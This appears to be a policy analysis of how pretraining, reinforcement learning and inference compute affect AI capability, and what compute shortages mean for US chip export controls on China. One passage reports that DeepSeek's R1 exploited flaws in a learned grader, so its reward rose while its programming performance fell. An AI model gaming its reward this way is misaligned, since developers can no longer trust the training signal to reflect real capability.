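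Epoch AI explains the decision with a rough calculation. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, say $200 million against $2 million. New techniques for reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling the $2 million costs an extra $4 million, while tripling the $200 million costs an extra $400 million. A company with that split should increase post-training first, even if pretraining still improves models exactly as its scaling curve predicts.

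OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments. Each experiment costs more on a larger model, and competitors were pressing. The cost of serving users may also have mattered. A comment in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that most of the models of 2025 were smaller than their developers' training compute justified, and that newer Nvidia systems would make larger ones easy to serve in 2026. If these accounts are right, a shortage of compute was one reason the largest developers stopped making their models larger.

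### Did pretraining grow again in 2026?

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the pause would be short. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending on post-training would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months and would no longer be small compared with spending on pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

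The forecast seems to have been right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, but the number of chips doesn't show how much compute went to each. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment. The size of the training run is therefore only indirect evidence that OpenAI used more compute for pretraining than ever before.

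Outsiders can only guess how much pretraining contributed to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a "striking leap" over its previous frontier model. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that larger or better pretraining accounts for a substantial part of the improvement, and speculates from Anthropic's total supply of compute that the run used about 10^27 FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that such a run would be roughly on Epoch AI's long-term trend. As of mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI had estimated was still xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

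Developers were again paying for very large runs in 2026. They probably expected some benefit, but they could be wrong, and none has published a comparison that isolates what pretraining contributed. Overall capability did not stall during the supposed plateau. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. We would expect this speedup if companies had found a better use for compute.

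### A "scaling wall" on a test with a ceiling

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) gives the most explicit calculation of a plateau. Shukla plots models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro against their training compute and draws a sigmoid anchored to two of those models, Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90% at 10^25 FLOP, a score he treats as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence, and flattens near 95%. He concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scale alone is no longer a path to general intelligence.

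Most of this result comes from the test's ceiling. A model that scores 90% on a test with a ceiling of 95% can gain at most 5 points, however much compute its developer adds. Over three tenfold increases in compute, that averages at most 1.7 points per increase. Subtracting the score from the ceiling and dividing by three gives the headline figure without any information about how compute affects models.

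An unchanged scaling law also predicts small gains at the top of a test. The table shows a model that starts at 90% on a test, using the idealised accuracy formula and the exponents for loss (0.155) and time horizon (0.454) from earlier.

| Training compute | Accuracy | Reducible loss | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 100% of initial value | 1 hour |
| 10 times more | 93% | 70% | 2.8 hours |
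| 100 times more | 95% | 49% | 8 hours |
| 1,000 times more | 96.5% | 34% | 23 hours |

Accuracy rises by 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5 points, close to Shukla's figure, while the time horizon nearly triples at every step. An analyst who looked only at the accuracy column would conclude that progress had stalled.

Real scores show the same contrast. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where the older model already scored 94.6%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test, Astra scores 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. But a ceiling does not explain every small gain. On one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

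The fit has other problems. Shukla uses an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, but that is their exponent for parameters. The exponent for compute is 0.155. With the higher value, a tenfold increase in compute removes 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, so the curve climbs too steeply and flattens too early. Data from two models are also not enough to determine a sigmoid's ceiling, midpoint and steepness, so Shukla has to assume the ceiling. Shukla found that other families of curves agreed at high compute, but curves that all level off near the top of the same scale will agree there whether or not models stop improving.

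His estimates of the return are also inconsistent. Besides the estimate of 1 to 2 points, he gives about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. If the return starts at 12 and declines at the rate he fitted, the remaining gains add up to about 9 points. The curve would then end near 99%, well above his ceiling of 95%. The paper gives no reason to think that pretraining has fallen below its curve, though none of this shows that it is still on it.

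### The case for looser controls

In November 2024, Xu estimated in Interconnected that controls kept China one to two years behind, largely because the most advanced chips give a laboratory its greatest advantage in pretraining. If larger runs no longer improve models enough to justify their cost, he argued, the controls lose their effect about as fast as the scaling law weakens. He also expected reasoning models to shift demand from training to inference, which would make the most powerful training chips less important. Competition would then move to applications, where Chinese companies might have a small advantage. But he thought it unlikely that scaling would reach its limit soon, and expected the controls to weaken gradually rather than become useless overnight.

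Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on whether superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) is near. If it were a few years away and required chips that only the United States had, even a short delay for China could give America a permanent advantage. But scaling "seems to have hit a wall", according to the article, with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. In that case, strict controls would give up sales in the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers without securing a decisive lead for the United States.

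Xu's argument is about how large a lead the controls can produce, while Brookings' is mainly about how much that lead is worth. A government could therefore reject Xu's argument and still accept Brookings'. If no decisive breakthrough is near, a seven-month lead may not justify the controls, even if they account for all of it.

The Brookings article offers weak evidence, though. It appeared in February 2026, six months before OpenAI released Astra, and the ECI frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year. Zhipu's GLM-5, which the article says relied entirely on Chinese chips, shows that those chips can produce a capable model, but not that Zhipu would have gained nothing from more or better ones. The article's commercial argument also depends on Chinese companies wanting large numbers of American chips, which they would have little reason to buy if more compute had stopped being useful.

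### Where the compute goes instead

Most of a developer's compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about 10% going to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The total probably rose to about $9 billion in 2025, even though OpenAI's flagship model that year used less training compute than its predecessor. The smaller final run is therefore not evidence that OpenAI needed fewer chips.

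A better use for compute can even make chips more valuable. Suppose pretraining and RL each add to a model's capability with diminishing returns. After discovering RL, a developer moves compute out of pretraining until an extra unit adds the same capability in either use. Because the pretraining run is now smaller, an extra unit there adds more capability than it did before. Losing a chip therefore reduces the model's capability by more than it would have without RL.

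The switch can still help a follower for a while. When the new method needs only a few million dollars of compute, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can afford it too. This may be why DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has a higher ECI score than o1-preview, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The opening closes as the leader scales the method up, and by Epoch AI's growth estimate that takes about a year. (How much capability the additional RL compute then buys is a separate question.)

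Xu's point about the type of chip is harder to answer. Hu and Tong report that Nvidia dominates the market for training chips but could face more competition in inference. An investor told them that massive pretraining clusters would give way to distributed servers. If China can make or buy adequate inference chips, a shift towards inference would reduce its disadvantage even if total demand for compute keeps rising. But Astra's 100,000 chips at one site suggest that the leading developer still wanted a very large training cluster in 2026.

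### A slower frontier means a longer lag

A plateau can lengthen China's time lag, because when the leader's compute grows more slowly, the same compute deficit equals more months of the leader's progress. Chip supply could cause such a slowdown. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total chip production.

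The value of the longer lag depends on why the leader slowed down. If it slowed because chips are scarce, each tenfold increase in compute still adds about 9 ECI points, so a 16-fold deficit leaves the follower 11 points behind. If returns have fallen to 3 points per tenfold increase, the same deficit leaves the follower less than 4 points behind, although the lag in months is just as long. A government that cares about the lag gains from the slowdown in both cases, but one that cares about the capability gap loses most of its advantage in the second.

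### When a plateau would weaken the controls

The controls would lose most of their force if additional compute, however it was used, stopped improving models beyond some point. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute would reach that point 12 months after the leader if its effective compute grew 15-fold a year. If the controls froze its physical compute and methods became three times more efficient each year, the follower would need two and a half years. After that, more chips would let the leader serve more users but not give it a better model.

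A plateau in pretraining alone has a much smaller effect. It would weaken the controls only if returns to pretraining fell below the known curve, and either RL, experiments and inference couldn't use the compute at a similar return or they could do so on chips that China can get. A shortage of text could also narrow the gap, but only over several tenfold increases in compute, and only if synthetic data couldn't make up for the missing text.

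A developer could test whether pretraining is improving models less than expected by training a series of models with the same recipe, up to 10^27 FLOP, and comparing the largest model's results with a prediction from the smaller ones. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for GPT-4's loss. Until someone publishes such a test for a recent model, outsiders can look at the size of new flagship models, but this is a poor substitute because developers also choose size to suit their deadlines, chip supply and the cost of serving users.

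## What does more compute buy in reinforcement learning?

RL compute improves a model quickly at first, then more and more slowly as the model nears a ceiling that depends on its size, its training tasks and the method. When reasoning models were new, RL runs were so small that a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could do one of the same size. That period ended around the middle of 2025, when the largest RL runs had grown to about the size of pretraining runs. Since then, a shortage of chips has put developers at a disadvantage in both pretraining and RL.

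### Where the compute goes

An RL run repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Generation: the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch.
2. Scoring: a program or another model grades each attempt.
3. Update: training software changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a version of the R1 model that learned to reason through RL alone. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. A program graded them by comparing final answers with known solutions or by running code against tests.

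The update depends on how an attempt did compared with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed and a success scores one point, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

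Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run generate attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used 80 chips for a typical run, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. Generation used more chips even though it takes only about two operations per parameter per token, compared with about six for an update. If both groups of chips are always busy and every attempt is used once, each generating chip does about a twelfth as much calculation per second as each updating chip. This is because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often leaves its arithmetic units idle. An update processes all the tokens of a finished attempt together.

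Generating attempts in reinforcement learning needs fast memory more than raw processing power, so limits on a chip's processing power restrict it less than they restrict pretraining, and limits on fast memory restrict it more. Generation also needs less communication between chips, because each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can write its attempts independently. Khatri and colleagues let the chips updating the model run up to eight updates ahead of the chips generating attempts, and this worked as well as a limit of four. This suggests that a developer without one very large cluster could spread generation over several smaller ones, though it would still need well-connected chips for the updates and for pretraining.

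Scoring takes little compute when a program can check the answer. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off between rewarding the final outcome, which takes little compute but gives a weak signal, and scoring with a learned grader, which can judge the intermediate steps but uses inference compute for every grade.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of returns to RL compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, then measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They tried individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested combinations in runs of 16,000, and used the best recipe, ScaleRL, for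 a run of 100,000.

They fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

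The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of the 100,000-hour run and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The run leveled off near 0.65. A power law with a free ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Some choices raise the ceiling but slow the model's progress towards it, as the fitted values show:

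| Recipe | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours for half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL with 768 attempts per update | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Attempts up to about 32,000 tokens long instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The returns to compute also depend on the training method. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, and some formulas for updating the model have higher ceilings than others. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts or how to keep the chips that generate attempts from standing idle, mainly affect efficiency. The effects of these choices overlap, and the ceiling hardly changed when Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe.

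A company that had only the 0.52 recipe could not reach 0.61 by buying more chips, so knowing better methods can matter more than compute here. But researchers need chips to find out which methods are better, because Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes that look best in short runs fall behind in long ones.

### What a tenfold deficit costs

The table applies the curve for 2,048 attempts per update (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) to two developers with the same model and tasks. The leader uses ten times as much RL compute as the follower. The percentages are shares of the possible gain, A − R₀.

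| Leader's GPU-hours | Follower's GPU-hours | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 85% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

Because of the compute deficit, the follower misses three quarters of the possible gain on the steep part of the curve, but only about 2% on the flat part. The million-hour figure is an extrapolation. In pretraining, a tenfold deficit leaves the follower's reducible loss about 43% higher at any scale. The flat part of the RL curve also follows a power law, but a much steeper one. Ten times more compute achieves 98% of the remaining gain there, whereas in pretraining it removes 30% of the reducible loss.

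The middle row overstates how far a follower with 10,000 GPU-hours would fall behind, because that follower would choose a different recipe. With 768 attempts per update, it would get 93% of the way to the lower ceiling of 0.610. If the model starts with a pass rate of 20%, this choice cuts the leader's advantage from 23 percentage points to 5. The true advantage is probably somewhat larger, since runs with smaller batches stopped improving earlier on separate benchmarks.

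The leader can also move off the flat part by applying RL to a larger model or to new tasks, which starts a new curve. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. A deficit in pretraining therefore also reduces what RL can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in small language models trained on chess games. The loss after pretraining predicted how well a model played after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. Chess models with at most a billion parameters are very different from commercial systems, but the result agrees with the comparison between Scout and the smaller model.

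Researchers disagree about whether leading models are near a ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, including on tasks outside the training set. A straight line like this has no ceiling, but it can be hard to distinguish from an S-curve, which levels off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both curves to early data from two RL runs of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and both fitted almost equally well. When the researchers continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

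### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a small amount of RL compute could improve a model when the method was new. During RL, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, *DeepSeek-R1* gives these costs:

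| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $6 million to train at the same price. It also leaves out salaries and earlier experiments on a smaller model. Repeating the work from scratch would have cost a company at least 20 times the total, but for a company that already had a strong base model, RL added only about 5% to the cost of training.

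Before DeepSeek released these costs, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave a higher estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL training, or only 20% of the cost of pretraining. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of DeepScaleR, which builds on a DeepSeek model, reported a far lower total cost of about $4,500.

Some of these compute budgets were small because the developers also used distillation. Microsoft used less than 0.01% as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Phi-4-reasoning, by Epoch AI's estimate, but it had first trained the model on outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia had likewise trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on outputs from R1. A small RL budget therefore doesn't show how much compute a developer would need to reach the same level without a stronger model to copy.

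### Did cheap growth in RL have to end?

OpenAI's o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to RL compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that RL compute could keep growing at this pace for perhaps another year. Once an RL run is as large as the largest training runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year.

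Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reached a bleaker conclusion in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He compared two charts OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so Ord calculated that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. By the same rule, ten times more RL compute is worth about three times more inference compute. He found support for this in later models, since o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3.

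Ord then roughly compared RL with pretraining, where compute grew 100-fold between early GPT generations. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute gives a similar gain to one of those increases, so matching it through RL would take a million times more RL compute. He attributes the poor return to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may get a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

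RL was nevertheless a bargain while it started from a small base, as Ord's cost argument shows. Here pretraining costs 100 units, and a company makes its RL run ten times larger:

| RL cost before | RL cost after | Increase in total training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 82% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.5-fold in total |

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's estimate of the return but not the arithmetic in this table. OpenAI's charts show few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axis. It also had little reason to make RL efficient when RL cost almost nothing. Better algorithms can make the curve much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of the method that DeepSeek used, although at far smaller scales than o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, Ord's 10,000-fold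 requirement would fall to 100-fold, and RL would be as productive as inference.

This makes Ord's 10,000-fold figure a poor guide to RL in 2026. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the return depends on how the base model and the set of problems interact, as well as on total compute, which is another reason not to expect one universal figure. The slowdown in growth is better supported, because it follows from budgets alone. RL compute that grows tenfold every four months rises a thousandfold in a year. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, RL would contribute only a fifth as much improvement each year, even with an unchanged slope.

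The ECI frontier kept rising after RL could no longer be scaled up at little expense. This doesn't settle the dispute about RL, because larger pretraining runs and better methods may have made up for a smaller contribution from RL.

### How large were RL runs by 2026?

According to Ord, a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the RL part at about 2.5 × 10^26. DeepSeek's reported costs imply roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's RL training, and Epoch AI's older estimate was 6 × 10^23. By these estimates, the largest known American RL run used 400 to 1,500 times as much compute as R1's, six months later.

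In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to spending equally on the two stages but had not quite reached that point. If Hindustan Times is right that RL and related techniques take more than half of American companies' compute, those companies have since passed it. In August 2026, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Neither statement gives the size of a run in FLOP.

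There is less evidence for China. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. If that figure covers all of the model's training and half went to RL, its RL run used about a hundredth as much compute as Grok 4's. SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta Superintelligence* calls Chinese laboratories "too compute poor" to reach the frontier, but this is a general opinion without figures for RL. The gap in RL compute between the United States and China is probably large, but its size in 2026 is uncertain.

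### When the follower can no longer keep up

The table shows how much compute the follower would need to match the leader's RL run if the follower's pretraining run were a sixteenth the size of the leader's.

| Leader's RL run, as a share of its own pretraining | Equal RL run, as a share of the follower's pretraining |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 160% |
| 100% | 1,600% |

If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, the leader moves from the first row to the third in eight months. Matching the leader's run then takes more compute than the follower's entire pretraining. The follower can keep up somewhat longer by using a smaller model, though that model's maximum performance is lower. A model with a quarter as many parameters uses about a quarter as much compute for each attempt of the same length, so in the third row the follower can make as many attempts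 as the leader with 40% of the compute it used for pretraining.

R1 appeared when companies had only begun to scale up their spending on RL. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moment a "crossover point", when raising the RL budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and said companies were working to scale it to hundreds of millions and billions. R1 is therefore good evidence that chip controls do little to stop a follower from adopting a new method while it is cheap. It is much weaker evidence of what the controls do once the leader spends hundreds of millions of dollars on RL. If researchers discover another method that starts out equally cheap, followers will again have a chance to adopt it despite the controls.

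Earlier estimates of how much a compute deficit reduces capability may now be too low. The figure of about 11 ECI points for a 16-fold deficit comes from models that were not trained to reason. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a 16-fold deficit in RL compute alone would lower AIME scores by about 20 percentage points in the middle of the score range. This loss would add to the loss from weaker pretraining, but nobody has measured the combined effect in ECI points.

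### Training tasks cost money as well as chips

More RL compute helps only if the developer has suitable problems to train the model on. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so the developer needs harder ones as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Dropping problems saves compute but uses up the supply.

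Competition mathematics problems come with answers, and a compiler can test short programs. Tasks based on long office or engineering jobs are harder to build, because the developer needs realistic software for the model to work in and a reliable way to judge the result. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare medical training data for Muse Spark. Epoch AI warns that a shortage of diverse problems could stop RL from scaling, and that developers may have to run many parallel experiments to learn which problems and graders work.

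Training against a poor grader can waste compute. DeepSeek found that when it used a learned model to judge helpfulness, R1 could exploit the grader's flaws, so the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its second RL stage.

Chip controls don't directly affect the cost of experts and task design, and ChinaTalk reports that a follower can sometimes buy the same tasks later at a lower price. If good tasks are scarcer than chips, the leader's extra chips give it less of an advantage. However, synthetic tasks and learned graders use compute, so a developer with plenty of it has more ways to make up for a shortage of good tasks.

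### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

If RL only makes a model use abilities it acquired in pretraining more reliably, then pretraining limits what a follower can achieve, and a modest amount of RL may be enough to reach that limit. If RL adds abilities, a leader with a large RL budget can train its models to do things that a follower's models cannot. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* takes the first view, describing RL in its subtitle as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning".

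One way to test what RL changes is to give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. If it then solves more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, RL has made it more reliable but narrower. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

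Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL, sampling 16 answers per question each time. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may be new, or the original model may use them so rarely that they did not appear in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a fixed number of tries.

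For long tasks, the distinction matters less than it seems. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a job right. If it succeeds on each step 80% of the time, it completes the job about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises that rate to 98%, it completes the job more than a third of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. Epoch AI similarly observes that RL has enabled models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

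A government worried about what a rival's models can do should therefore count this as a gain in capability, whether or not the models already had the underlying skills. That dispute matters more for how a follower should divide scarce chips between pretraining and RL. To the extent that RL draws on existing abilities, a follower that cuts pretraining to free chips for a larger RL run also reduces what that run can bring out.

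## What does a shortage of inference compute cost?

A shortage of inference compute reduces the amount of work a developer's models can do more than it reduces the quality of their work on any one task. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips can let its model reason as long as the leader's about an important problem, but it can do this for only about a tenth as many problems. If its model is also weaker and has to reason longer to match the leader's, it can handle even fewer.

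Developers use inference compute to let a model work longer on one task, to serve more tasks and users, and to generate training data, as in reinforcement learning. A shortage affects each use differently.

### Longer work on one task

The simplest way to use more compute on a task is to let the model write more tokens. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, until the rate levels off.

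A developer can also run the model on a problem several times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten needs seven attempts for a better than even chance of solving it. A model that solves it one time in a thousand needs 693, and more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving it.

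On a whole benchmark, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a slower improvement. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives their law as

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. The improvement is slower because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. If all the problems were equally hard, the unsolved share would shrink exponentially, as Fogelson and colleagues point out.

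In one of the 2024 experiments, a DeepSeek programming model tried to fix faults in real software. Its coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Fitting a curve of this form to the two DeepSeek results gives a b of about 0.21. On that curve, the model would have needed about 40 attempts to reach 43%, and it would have solved about 35% with a sixteenth of the 250 attempts, or about 16.

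Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so users still need a way to pick out the right one. Tests can do this for software, and proof checkers for formal mathematics. Where no such automatic check exists, Brown and colleagues found that majority votes and learned graders stopped benefiting from more attempts after several hundred.

### What larger token budgets achieved by 2026

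AISI has since tested much newer models with far larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit any number of answers. The table compares the results with those at the largest budget evaluators typically use. The last column is calculated from the others.

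| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
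| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

TerminalBench's gain is small only because the budget rose by just 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

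Feedback accounts for some of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they were not. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A shortage of inference compute should therefore matter more for programming and hacking than for medical advice.

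The inference budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimates that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon on narrow cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. If the horizon follows a power law in tokens, cutting the budget 16-fold shortens it about sixfold. The earlier estimate implies that a 16-fold deficit in training compute shortens it only about 3.5-fold, but that estimate uses different tasks and a 50% success rate. The number of tokens a task requires grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

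However, a chip shortage rarely forces a developer to accept the smaller token budget for a task it cares about. Z.AI charged $1.92 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chinese Models Are on Track to Win the Agentic AI Price War*, so 50 million tokens cost less than $100. The shortage matters when thousands of customers each want that many tokens at once.

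### How much extra inference does a weaker model need?

A developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more compute for each answer. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques that trade one kind of compute for the other, including step-by-step reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they expected each technique, as a rule of thumb, to save about a factor of ten in training compute in exchange for using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

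*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked this rule against recent models. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts give 14-fold.

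If the weaker model is smaller, using fourteen times as many tokens takes less than fourteen times as much compute. A developer that follows the Chinchilla rule with a tenth of the training compute builds a model with about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third as much compute. The weaker model then needs about 4.5 times as much compute per task.

The next table extends this example to other deficits. It assumes that the follower is short of training and inference compute by the same ratio and makes up for weaker training entirely by reasoning longer.

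| Leader's compute divided by the follower's | Tokens the follower needs per task | Compute the follower needs per task | Tasks the follower can complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 times the leader's | 2.5 times the leader's | 1/10 of the leader's |
| 10 | 14 times | 4.5 times | 1/45 |
| 16 | 25 times | 6 times | 1/100 |

Two countries' models could thus get the same score while one country completes a hundred times as many tasks as the other. The figures are rough because they extrapolate from one score on one benchmark, and the models compared also differed in age and training methods. Distillation would shrink the follower's disadvantage by improving its model without a larger training run.

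The trade works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, although that number was higher for newer models.

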